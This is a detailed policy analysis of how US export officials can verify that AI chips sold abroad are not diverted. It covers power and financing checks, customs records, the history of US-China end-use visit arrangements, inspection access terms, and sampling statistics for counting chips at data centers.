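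A hypothetical buyer orders 20,000 H200s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need 14 megawatts at full load. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and 2,500 of these would need up to 25.5 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses depend on the building and the climate, but if they add 30%, the site needs about 33 megawatts.

The examiner can compare the chips' power needs with the buyer's grid connection agreement. If the utility has promised only 10 megawatts, the site can run about 6,000 of the 20,000 chips at full load. The buyer may be waiting for a second power line, in which case the utility should have a signed order and a completion date. If it doesn't, the examiner should ask where the other 14,000 chips are going.

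A surplus of power is harder to interpret. A 100-megawatt site could hold undeclared chips, but the extra power could also be for other tenants or planned expansion.

Floor space is a weaker test. With four servers per rack, the order fills 625 racks, each drawing about 41 kilowatts. Many older data centers were built for less than 10 kilowatts per rack, so their operators might have to spread the same servers over thousands of racks or install new cooling. A floor plan is therefore useful mainly together with the cooling design. It can expose a crude lie, such as a small office declared as a data center, but it can't distinguish 15,000 chips from 20,000.

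### The money test, with an example

The next test compares the cost of the hardware with the buyer's financing and its customers' contracts. The figures here are illustrative. The rental price varies with the chip, the length of the contract and the month, so an examiner should replace it with current quotes for comparable contracts.

Suppose the buyer of the 20,000 chips plans to rent them out at $2.50 per chip per hour and expects customers to use them 70% of the time. The yearly revenue is

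20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.70 × $2.50 = $306.6 million.

The buyer has disclosed contracts worth $40 million a year. At the same price and rate of use, these account for about 2,600 chips, or 13% of the order.

At an assumed $35,000 per chip, including the servers and network, the order costs $700 million. If the buyer borrows $600 million at 10% interest, it owes $60 million in interest in the first year. The contracts don't cover even the interest, and the buyer must also pay for electricity and staff and eventually repay the loan. Either the lender expects other revenue or someone is willing to take a large loss.

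A buyer's disclosed contracts may cover only some of the chips it wants to buy for innocent reasons. Customers often don't sign until a cluster is running. The buyer may plan to sell computing power by the hour, without long contracts, or to train its own models on most of the chips. It may have left out some contracts because its customers insisted on secrecy. Deliveries might also be spread over three years, so the first year's contracts need to cover only the first few thousand chips.

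The gap could also mean the buyer has a large customer it does not want to name, or plans to resell most of the chips. A foreign government or a Chinese developer might be subsidizing the purchase because it values access to the chips more than profit.

A buyer that expects customers later should have a sales forecast, which its lender has probably examined closely. A company that intends to train its own models should have a budget for that work and staff who can do it. If the buyer can't produce this evidence, BIS could license 3,000 chips first and allow more as the buyer signs contracts. This would suit most rental businesses, but not an honest developer that needs all 20,000 chips for one training run.

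Even at a lower price of $1.50 an hour, the expected revenue is $184 million, still more than four times the value of the disclosed contracts. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the file is incomplete, but not that the buyer has done anything wrong.

But such figures could easily obscure a small diversion. The 758 H200s that would put a data center over the November 2026 rule's threshold for Chinese customers would earn only about $11.6 million a year at these rates, while a 50-cent change in the assumed hourly price changes the buyer's estimated total revenue by $61 million. The revenue check can reveal that 17,000 chips have no known customer, but it can't identify a prohibited customer using 4% of the cluster. To do that, officials need to check what customers compute.

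### Customs records and declared stock

After delivery, the examiner can compare the buyer's declared stock of chips with the records of the companies that shipped them. The stock at the start of the period, plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the stock at the end.

In its 2024 program, BIS created an extra record for this purpose by requiring exporters to give the operator written notice of what they had shipped under the program. Both sides had to keep the notices. If an exporter's notices list 20,000 chips and the operator reports 18,000, one of them may have made a mistake or be hiding something, or some of the chips may still be at sea. The examiner therefore has to compare delivery dates before accusing anyone.

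Customs records are less precise. They usually give a product category, a weight and a value, but no serial numbers, and the category may include ordinary servers. An examiner has to work from the value. Suppose the buyer's imports match its $700 million order, but over the next year it exports $105 million of "computer parts". At $35,000 per chip, that could be 3,000 chips. It could also be old equipment, or faulty boards going back for repair. The export declarations should name a recipient whom the examiner can call to check.

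The method misses resales within the country. It also depends on the host government sharing its records. Malaysia's plan to check whether imported chips have been re-exported, for example, would help only if Malaysian officials shared their findings.

### False and outdated statements

A buyer may tell the truth on the day it applies and then take on different customers. The 2024 program dealt with this by treating the application as a continuing representation, so the operator had to report any material change promptly. It did not define which changes were material. A cloud company gains and loses customers every week, so its lawyers could argue that a new one was routine.

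Half-yearly reporting also allowed delays. A chip that arrived on January 2 did not have to appear in a report until July 15. The operator had to list its "current customers" and might have argued that this excluded a company that rented chips from January to May. BIS could have replied that the report had to cover the entire half-year. The ambiguity matters because five months on a medium-sized cluster was enough to train DeepSeek's V3.

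A deliberate lie carries heavier risks, since a person who willfully violates the export regulations faces up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But American prosecutors may never be able to bring a director in Shenzhen to trial, so the more credible threat to a foreign buyer is that it will receive no more chips.

The seller also has reason to be careful. Morrison Foerster explains that whether a seller violates the November rule depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But a seller that asked the right questions and received a convincing forgery may have done nothing illegal, and the chips would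 be just as hard to recover.

### Secrets, privacy and competitors

An honest buyer may also resist disclosure. A rival that saw the buyer's list of potential customers could approach them, and a customer may not want competitors to know that it is about to train a large model. Many cloud contracts therefore forbid the operator from naming the customer.

The 2024 program excused operators from naming customers if a law prohibited it, but left unclear whether a confidentiality clause also counted. Such a clause probably should not count, because operators write these contracts and could exempt themselves. New contracts can permit disclosure to export control officials. For existing contracts, the operator can ask customers for consent, and a refusal is also useful information.

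Privacy law is a more serious obstacle in some countries. The European Union's data protection law covers information about people rather than companies, so it applies to information about shareholders, account holders and employees but not to most of a corporate customer list. China's Data Security Law goes further by forbidding organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Because BIS investigates crimes as well as licensing exports, a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that the ban covers a list of its remote users. If it does, the Chinese government could decide how much of the January 2026 certification its companies may complete.

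Section 1761(h) of the US Export Control Reform Act bars officials from releasing license applications and the information submitted with them to the public, even under freedom of information requests, unless the secretary of commerce determines that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still obtain them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without authorization must be fired and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

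These are fairly strong protections against a leak to the public. They may not reassure a foreign company that thinks the US government supports its American competitors, especially since the secretary who would judge the national interest also promotes American exports.

The information could also leak before it reaches BIS. Under the January rule, the buyer discloses its screening procedures and remote users to the exporter, which may sell to the buyer's competitors or run its own cloud service. Section 1761(h) does not stop an exporter from using what it learns, so the buyer needs a confidentiality agreement. A better arrangement would let the buyer send sensitive information directly to BIS, as operators could under the 2024 program. The exporter would then certify only what it knows.

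Chinese critics object to the demands themselves. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes BIS's review as "a largely one-way transparency requirement" under which applicants reveal their business model, the companies that rent their computing power and even the architecture of their models. An examiner does need to know the business model and the customers. But model architecture does not appear on the published lists for either the 2024 application or the January 2026 certification, and officials have little need of it to establish who owns a buyer or whether it can pay.

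### China's questions about rare earths

American and European companies had a similar complaint about China in 2025. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and China processes most of the world's supply. On April 4, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Chinese exporters applied for the licenses, but needed documents from their foreign customers to show how the materials would be used.

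In June, the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was asking for production details and confidential customer lists. B&C Speakers, an Italian loudspeaker maker, said it had been asked for pictures and videos of its production line, the names of some customers and purchase orders. Companies feared that the information would end up with Chinese competitors. Some of it was surely relevant to the stated purpose, since a purchase order from a loudspeaker shop is decent evidence that a magnet will not be used in a missile. A video of the production line can also show that a factory is real, but a competitor may learn from it how to build a similar one.

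Many companies complied because they had few other suppliers. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and shortages stopped some car production, including at a Ford plant in Chicago. Exports recovered over the summer as China approved more applications.

On October 9, China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After President Trump and President Xi met on October 30, China suspended those controls until November 10, 2026. The April license requirement stayed in place. The White House said China would also issue general licenses, which allow repeated shipments, and in December the Chinese ministry confirmed it had approved some.

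General licenses reduce the delay and the number of times a company must explain itself, but not necessarily how much it must reveal. They also do nothing about information it has already handed over. A foreign data center operator would face the same problem if it gave BIS its customer list and then failed to get the chips.

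## Getting permission to enter, and responding to refusal

A buyer can email its customer list to BIS, but an officer has to enter another country to inspect the racks. American export regulations still apply to a chip in Johor, but American officials have little authority outside the United States.

### What US law authorizes

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The United States can forbid a Malaysian company to resell a chip and can punish the company by cutting off its supplies, but American officials may not enforce that rule in Malaysia unless Malaysia agrees. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

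The Export Control Reform Act doesn't give American officers a right to enter sites abroad. Section 1761(a) lets BIS conduct pre-license inspections and post-shipment verifications, and lets it investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". BIS later wrote these powers into the export regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Regulations Updated*. An officer who visits a site in Johor therefore acts within American law, but a Malaysian security guard has no duty to open the door. *Export Controls* (2004), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that BIS's special agents could make arrests and seize goods at home but could not conduct investigations during post-shipment checks abroad. An officer who finds an empty rack can ask about it and report it to Washington.

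Whether a polite visit exercises state power is debatable. Embassy staff often visit companies, and under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a diplomat's functions include using lawful means to find out about conditions in the host country. But an officer on an end-use check is collecting evidence that could put the company on a blacklist, which closely resembles law enforcement.

In practice, the host government decides which view applies. GAO found that in the early 2000s, Hong Kong and Russia did not require the United States to tell them about planned checks, though Russian state bodies sometimes wanted advance clearance. India had kept American officials out of some facilities, but in May 2003 it let them into every one they asked to see. China insisted on its own protocols and limited the number of checks each year.

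### Permission from the buyer, the landlord and the host government

| Who must agree | What the agreement allows | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | Officers can see the chips and the records the buyer controls | BIS can refuse or revoke the license, but cannot force its way in |
| Landlord, if the buyer rents space | Officers can enter the building and reach the buyer's racks | The buyer is willing, but the officers get no farther than the lobby |
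| Host government | Foreign officials can do official work in the country | The visit may be illegal, and the host government may punish staff who help |

The buyer usually agrees to site visits in the license application or the sales contract. Under the 2024 program for data centers, BIS considered whether an operator had agreed to on-site reviews, and § 748.15(f)(2) of the export regulations required approved operators to let officials review their records on site. *50 U.S.C. § 4819*, the penalties section of the Export Control Reform Act, makes it unlawful to fail to do something a license requires, so a buyer that accepts a visit condition and then refuses entry breaks American law.

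Buyers can't knowingly accept license conditions they haven't seen, and only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia had a copy of theirs. Indian companies often thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale, and one gave the auditors its sales contract when they asked for the license conditions. GAO recommended that exporters inform end users of the conditions in writing. The regulations now require this, so buyers have less excuse for not expecting an inspection.

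Many cloud companies rent space in a building that someone else runs, and it is easy to overlook that a site visit needs the landlord's permission too. The landlord is not a party to the export and may never have heard of the license. It has probably promised its other tenants that strangers will not walk past their equipment or take photographs. A short letter of consent solves the problem if the buyer asks for it before signing the lease. Once the racks are installed, the landlord has little reason to agree. If it refuses, the BIS officer can't complete the check, just as if the buyer had refused to cooperate.

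A host government can give permission in a general agreement, in a letter about one company, or by not objecting. The 2024 program considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. A company that wanted approval had to get its own government to contact the US Commerce and State Departments. This requirement was sensible because officials had to identify a responsible ministry before the chips left. But a government can promise safe use without promising to admit anyone, so the assurance should mention visits explicitly.

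### How China and the United States arranged visits

A government can refuse a site visit even when the buyer agrees to it, as happened in China. From the early 1980s, the Chinese government generally refused post-shipment verifications on grounds of national sovereignty, while American companies continued to sell computers to China. According to the White House (1998), the two governments agreed on practices for end-use visits in June 1998, during President Clinton's visit to Beijing.

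The United States and China did not publish the terms of their arrangement. Members of Congress who reviewed them complained that China treated American requests as non-binding and decided whether and when each visit would happen. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation. China would not allow a visit more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could wait until the seventh month to move the machine. The arrangement also excluded computers shipped before June 26, 1998, and those that needed no license.

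By mid-November, the Commerce Department had completed one post-shipment check on a high-performance computer, and another was pending. *Thought Running Counter to Historical Trend* (1999), China's official reply to its American critics, reported more cooperation, stating that China had arranged six of the seven visits the United States requested in the six months after the agreement. Both counts could be right, since the American figure covers a shorter period and only one kind of check. Understaffing may have caused some of the delay, as the Chinese office that was to issue the supporting certificates reportedly had a staff of five.

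The pace of visits improved, and the Commerce Department announced its 100th end-use check in China in October 2000. Most of the 100 involved high-performance computers. So the critics were wrong if they expected the arrangement to produce very few visits. But the number of visits is not evidence against their more serious complaint, which was about Chinese control over the timing.

In April 2004, the U.S. and Chinese commerce ministries signed the End-Use Visit Understanding. It set out procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes, according to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official summary of that month's trade talks. It also allowed more checks than before, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). The text is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much notice China receives or who must attend. In October 2004, Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said American teams were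 visiting sites on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004).

Juster also said that BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it the access it needed. India had received easier licensing for its space program and some nuclear power plants after it promised to prevent diversion. China evidently wanted similar benefits. In a joint review two years later, the ministries still described full implementation of the understanding as "essential" to high-technology trade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006).

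The 2004 understanding on visits covered only goods for which the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had issued an End-User Statement, a document confirming the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required these statements for most licensed exports worth more than $50,000. The same rule also created the original validated end user program, which let the Chinese companies that the US Commerce Department trusted most buy without a license. These companies therefore needed no statement, so the understanding did not cover them.

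In October 2007, Commerce approved the first five companies, all of which had committed to accept on-site reviews. That month, the Chinese ministry forbade Chinese companies to host foreign officials for export control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked Commerce not to approve any more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms.

As a workaround, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain End-User Statements voluntarily. GAO reported that some suppliers went back to ordinary licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. The two governments postponed the one review that Commerce had requested, and GAO recommended suspending the program in China. Commerce replied that the 2004 understanding was an adequate basis for visits. But in late 2008, an American official said the program would be "fixed or ended" before President Bush left office in January. Export Law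 Blog wondered why BIS had ever expected to carry out official inspections in foreign countries, which are understandably sensitive about their sovereignty.

China agreed to site visits in early 2009, and BIS approved another Chinese company that April, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. For more than a year before the agreement, the companies BIS had already approved were allowed to receive controlled goods while the two governments argued over whether anyone could inspect them. Commerce would have had more leverage if it had settled the terms of entry before approving them.

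### What BIS does when a check fails

When a check fails, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first has to work out why. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) says that officials may be unable to find the company at its stated address, or the host government may ignore, refuse or keep delaying the request. In other cases the visit takes place, but the company can't produce the goods or documents showing what happened to them. For any of these reasons, BIS may add the company to the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm.

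Under § 744.15 of the export regulations, suppliers can still sell to a listed company, but under added restrictions. They can't use license exceptions, which allow certain exports without the license they would otherwise need. Before shipping goods that need no license, suppliers must get a signed statement from the company. They must also file an electronic declaration for every physical shipment to the company of goods covered by the regulations.

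For a cloud company in Malaysia, being listed now has little direct effect on buying AI chips, because since November 2026 those chips have needed a license even if the buyer isn't listed. The listing makes it harder to buy ordinary servers and network equipment, and banks and customers can see it too. BIS would probably also examine the company's next chip application closely.

For many years, a government could leave its companies on the Unverified List indefinitely by blocking visits. On October 7, 2022, BIS set deadlines in a policy memorandum. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes the steps:

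1. BIS requests an end-use check, which officials must schedule and carry out within 60 days.
2. If the check has not happened by then, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
3. If BIS lists the company because its government did not cooperate, a second period of 60 days begins.
4. If officials still can't complete the check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, where it needs a license for whatever goods the listing specifies.

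Suppose that on March 1 BIS asks to visit a data center. The first 60-day period ends on April 30. If BIS publishes the listing on May 7, the second ends on July 6. The process takes at least four months, and longer if officials need time to agree on the listings. A buyer that has already sold the chips therefore has plenty of time to prepare an explanation or borrow similar chips, so the deadlines are more useful for getting a reluctant ministry to respond than for catching a smuggler.

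The End-User Review Committee, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, can move a company to the Entity List by majority vote. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it. Getting off the Unverified List is simpler because the company only has to demonstrate its good faith to a single BIS official, which in practice usually means passing a check.

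The policy can punish a company for something its government did. BIS amended § 744.11 on the same day to say that a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a government that prevents a check. This is hard on honest companies that want to be inspected, but BIS justifies it by saying that it can't tell them from dishonest ones while the government keeps officers away. The policy also gives companies a reason to lobby their own ministry to allow a visit. That pressure is weaker where a government would rather its companies buy domestic chips.

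### China's response to the deadlines

On the day it announced the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory and ShanghaiTech University. For parties already on the list, the second period began that day, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. That period ended on December 6.

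Access to sites in China had been poor. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former U.S. Commerce Department official, said the Chinese Ministry of Commerce routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

China began to cooperate before the deadline had done much damage. In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after successful checks. It moved nine Russian parties from that list to the Entity List because their government had prevented checks. BIS also added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List that month, but cited the risk that the company would divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision. In August 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List. Days later, American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of a new group on export control enforcement, where the Americans explained how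 they expected end-use checks to work, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

The timing is good evidence that the threat worked, at least for companies that China wanted to protect. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the visits, because a ministry that agrees to a check within 60 days can still choose a convenient day.

BIS was still using the second deadline in October 2024, when it added eight more companies in China, Germany, Pakistan and Turkey to the Unverified List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Unverified List With 8 Additions, 2 Removals* (2024). It is unclear whether officials still apply the deadlines strictly in late 2026. The 60-day periods come from a memorandum, which BIS can set aside much more easily than a regulation such as the amendment to § 744.11.

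### Pressure on the host government

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens action against countries. It says it will monitor for those that "tolerate evasion". Besides the import restrictions and licensing measures described earlier, it may impose temporary export prohibitions on the foreign companies and individuals involved.

BIS's summary of the rule does not say whether refusing a visit counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia, for example, could refuse American visits but send its own inspectors to every large data center. Treating that as tolerance would be unfair, and it would discourage the local enforcement that BIS needs. A government that refuses American visits, does no checks of its own and shares no customs records has a much weaker defense.

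The threat also has no timetable. Import restrictions could hurt thousands of Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with chips, so Washington may hesitate to impose them because one site refused entry. A threat to list a single company is more believable because the penalty is smaller.

### Laws against helping foreign officials

Some countries make it illegal to cooperate with a foreign inspector. Besides its 2007 order on hosting officials, China has the Data Security Law, which limits giving data to foreign agencies. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

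Democracies have such laws too. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who performs official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without authorization. It could apply to both the visiting officer and a Swiss employee who gathers evidence for the officer. A 1968 French law forbids giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Most chip exports to these countries currently need no license, but BIS can also check goods exported without one.

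Host governments can usually solve the problem by giving permission. The buyer should ask the responsible ministry before the chips arrive. The ministry can send an official to the visit or pass the records to BIS itself. An officer might also read the records on site without taking copies, though a cautious lawyer would want the ministry to confirm that this is allowed.

If the ministry refuses permission, the buyer has a good excuse but may still lose access to chips. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court held that France's blocking statute did not stop American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence, and BIS can deny the buyer's next license application without a court order.

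### Would the United States admit foreign inspectors?

In its 1999 reply, China called checks on computer users "not a common international practice" and presented its cooperation as a favor. A Malaysian official could object more sharply by asking whether Chinese or Malaysian inspectors may enter a data center in Virginia. The United States would almost certainly not allow Chinese inspectors in.

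Defenders of visits can reply that nobody has to buy American chips. A buyer that wants a scarce product can agree to an inspection in return, and the inspector sees only what the buyer has agreed to show. This is a decent argument, but China can use it too. Chinese officials have already asked foreign magnet buyers for videos of their production lines. If they asked to visit a motor factory in Ohio, the US government would have trouble explaining why the same principle did not apply.

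Another reply is that foreign inspectors already enter American workplaces, but the examples do not match chip visits well. Foreign drug regulators inspect American factories that make medicines for their markets, so the buyer's government is inspecting the seller. International inspectors visit chemical plants under a treaty in which each country accepts the duties it imposes on others.

The United States could answer much of the objection by offering friendly countries mutual terms. American chip factories depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, for example, and letting a Dutch official confirm that a machine is still in Arizona would be a small burden. This would make it easier for Malaysia or Brazil to accept visits without looking subordinate. It would do little for relations with China, because neither side trusts the other's inspectors.

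### Terms for an access condition

A license condition stating only that "the buyer shall permit inspections" leaves most of these disputes to be settled later. The terms below are illustrative and assume that BIS has written consent from the landlord and the host government before the first shipment.

| Subject | Possible term |
| --- | --- |
| Sites | The buyer lists every building that will hold the chips, including storage and repair sites, and gets approval before moving any |
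| Notice | Two working days for a routine visit, and less if BIS gives the host government a specific reason |
| Records | The buyer keeps delivery, serial number, repair and customer records for five years and shows them on request |
| Photographs | Officers may photograph the licensed chips and their labels; the buyer may check the pictures for other tenants' equipment |
| Resale | The buyer may not sell, lease or lend the chips without approval, and the new holder must first accept the same terms |
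| Subcontractors | The landlord, the maintenance company and any outside operator agree in writing to cooperate |
| Duration | The duty lasts until the buyer proves that it has destroyed, returned or lawfully sold the chips |
| Remedy | Missed visits stop further shipments, then support and spare parts, and finally lead BIS to revoke the license |

Listing the sites prevents a common problem, in which part of a shipment is somewhere the inspectors aren't visiting. GAO found that a company in India had sent a computer to its office in another city, so the agents could not inspect the whole shipment. The 2024 program was stricter than most licenses about moving chips, since an operator could move them within a country only to another of its own approved locations.

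The notice period is the hardest term to negotiate. A crew with trucks could probably bring 20 missing racks back within a week or two, so a month's warning would make a visit nearly useless against a buyer determined to cheat. But a data center can't admit strangers at any hour, and the host government may want to send someone along. Two working days' notice is feasible in Johor, because BIS's officer for Malaysia is based in nearby Singapore. It would be harder in Brazil, where BIS has no export control officer.

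License conditions may lapse while the chips are still in use, because chips can outlast the usual four-year license and because BIS releases buyers from the conditions when the goods no longer need a license. Repeating the conditions in the sales contract would keep the buyer bound by them, but the exporter would have to enforce them and may not want to sue a good customer.

The remedy should depend on who caused the refusal. A buyer that chooses to refuse entry should lose its shipments immediately. A buyer that can show letters asking its ministry for permission might get another 60 days, but would receive no new chips during that time. The contract could also require a deposit. For 1,440 chips at $35,000 each, a 10% deposit would be about $5 million. An independent bank could hold the money and return it in stages after successful visits, which would give the buyer a reason to keep admitting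 inspectors even if it had no plans to order more chips.

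## Planning a visit and counting the chips

Once the buyer, the landlord and the host government have agreed to a visit, BIS has to choose the site, gather records and decide how much warning to give. At the site, the officer compares inventories, examines machines and talks to staff. Afterwards BIS rates the buyer and follows up. The officer may have only two or three days in the building, too little time to examine every chip in a large data center by hand.

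### Choosing the site

BIS can send officers to the sites it suspects most or pick sites at random. Targeted visits should find more violations per trip. Random visits give operators that look respectable some reason to comply, and let officials estimate how common diversion is. If 6% of targeted visits find a violation, the rate among all buyers might be 1%, or above 6% if the targeting is bad.

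BIS targets its visits rather than choosing them at random. Its export compliance specialists, the analysts who pick the checks, are supposed to follow a yearly document on priorities, but most of the specialists interviewed by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not know about it or did not use it. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region. BIS's choices therefore have some of the unpredictability of random selection, but the results do not support the statistical estimates that a random sample would allow.

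For AI chips, BIS could reserve a fifth of its visits for sites drawn at random, with large sites more likely to be picked. It could choose the rest by risk, starting with buyers whose owners are obscure or whose contracts cover only a small part of their order.

### Gathering the records

Before a visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the waybill, the invoice or purchase order, and a description or picture of the goods. For a data center, the officer also needs the serial number of every chip and server.

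The buyer could supply the list of serial numbers but leave out chips it has resold. The seller's list is better evidence, though a seller that values the customer may tell it that BIS asked for the list. BIS could avoid this problem by requiring exporters to file serial numbers with every shipment, so it wouldn't have to request them just before a visit.

BIS does not require specialists to obtain the shipping documents. Without serial numbers, an officer can count servers but can't tell whether they are the right ones. The Inspector General's staff reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case management system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report.

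### Deciding how much notice to give

Two working days' notice lets an honest operator arrange for an engineer who can log in to the machines, but a dishonest one can still use the time to move some chips. The officer can limit this by announcing the visit without saying which servers will be examined. For example, the officer could name the site on Monday and ask for an inventory by the end of the day with the rack position of every chip, then wait until Wednesday morning to choose the servers. Any server the operator moves after submitting the inventory will no longer be at its listed position.

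Some host governments may insist on a month's notice. In that case, the officer can ask for three months of hourly electricity readings and server logs. If someone brought 20 racks back for the visit, power use will have jumped shortly beforehand, and the servers will have no logs for the weeks they were away. A buyer can forge its own logs fairly easily, so the officer should try to get the electricity readings from the utility.

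### Comparing the lists

The inventories are worth comparing before anyone enters the machine hall. The exporter's list for the company in Johor has 1,440 serial numbers. The company reports 1,404 chips installed, 12 in the storeroom and 24 away for repair, which also adds up to 1,440. But matching totals prove little, because a buyer that has sold some chips can still report the full number.

Suppose 30 serial numbers on the exporter's list do not appear on the buyer's, and the buyer has 30 chips the exporter never shipped. Warranty repairs could explain this, because manufacturers often replace a faulty unit with a different one. The manufacturer should then have a record that pairs each old number with a new one. If it has no such record, the buyer may have sold 30 chips and replaced them with others.

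The officer can find missing chips by starting from the list and looking for each chip in the racks, or find undeclared chips by starting from the racks and checking each chip against the list. Undeclared chips matter because they could be smuggled or belong to a tenant that the buyer never mentioned. Doing both checks takes longer. If time is short, the officer should start from the list, because a missing chip could be anywhere.

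Serial numbers also help if the buyer has two buildings. A crew could move servers overnight from the building the officer has just seen to the one scheduled for the next day. An officer who only counts servers would then count the same machines twice.

### Identifying a chip

Nvidia's data center GPUs come on a module or card with a printed serial number, and the server maker puts its own number on the server's case. Labels are simple to read, even when the server has no power. But the GPU's label is inside the server, so somebody usually has to shut the machine down and open it. The number on the outside is easier to reach, but it identifies only the case, which may be empty or contain older GPUs. Somebody can also peel off a label and stick it on another machine.

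A sealed carton is weaker evidence still, because the officer sees only what the shipper printed on it.

An electronic query avoids most of this. An administrator types a command, and Nvidia's software lists each GPU's model, serial number and a second unique identifier that is not printed on any label. The software can list only chips that are installed, powered and working, so an empty case would not appear. A script can query 1,440 chips in minutes.

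However, the answer comes from the buyer's own computer, and a dishonest administrator could alter the software to print whatever numbers the officer expects. To guard against this, the officer can use the secret cryptographic key that Nvidia has built into each data center GPU since the H100. The officer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the officer checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A recording of an earlier answer won't work, because the number is new each time.

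A valid signature does not prove that the chip is in the room, because a server in Johor could forward the officer's number to a chip in Shenzhen and pass back the answer. The officer can make this harder by having staff disconnect the server from outside networks during the test. The officer can also watch the power meter while the GPUs run a heavy calculation. Eight H200s draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, which is hard to fake with an empty case.

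In a November 2026 announcement, NVIDIA described a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and NVIDIA will require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs. The tool is most useful for tracking chips between visits, but an officer can also compare its records with the chips in the racks.

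The query reads only hardware information, and an employee can type the command while the officer watches, which may reassure operators who object that it disturbs their customers. In some clouds, only the customer controls the GPUs, so the operator can't run the command. The server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware, can usually still list the parts. The officer can also choose a few spare chips from their boxes and ask staff to install them in a test machine.

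A sensible visit therefore queries every running chip and uses a smaller hand-checked sample to find out whether the electronic answers are honest.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share p of the chips on the exporter's list is missing. A chip that the officer picks at random is present with probability 1 − p. If the officer picks n chips independently, all of them are present with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

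1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding a gap, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If 5% of the chips are missing, the officer needs 59 checks (2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up). If 1% are missing, the officer needs 299 (2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). Dividing 3 by the missing share gives nearly the same answers without a calculator.

| Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance of finding a gap with 59 checks |
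| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

The formula assumes that the site is much larger than the sample, but the correction for smaller sites is slight. In Johor, with 72 of the 1,440 chips missing, 58 checks are enough.

To detect a loss of 1% of the chips, the officer needs about the same sample at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 1,440. But 1% of the larger site is 1,000 chips, and 758 H100s are enough to exceed the November 2026 rule's threshold for Chinese customers. The officer would need nearly 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of noticing that 100 chips are missing. At a site of that size, only the electronic query can catch such a loss.

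Repeat visits make missing chips easier to detect. If 5% of the chips are missing, an officer who checks 20 chips has a 64% chance of noticing. With two visits of 20 checks each, the officer has an 87% chance, provided that the chips stay missing and the officer draws a fresh sample for the second visit.

A missing chip does not prove diversion. If an honest operator has 1% of its chips away for repair, an officer who checks 59 chips will find at least one missing 45% of the time. Before drawing the sample, the officer should remove chips whose absence is well documented by repair records, and check those records with the repair company.

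### Servers, rooms and hand-picked samples

The formula also assumes that checks are independent, but often they aren't. Eight chips may share a server, and a smuggler will probably take the whole server, so if one chip is present, the other seven probably are too. If 5% of the servers are gone, an officer who looks for 64 chips in eight servers has only a 34% chance of finding a gap, whereas 64 independent checks would give 96%. For a 95% chance, the officer needs to look for 59 servers.

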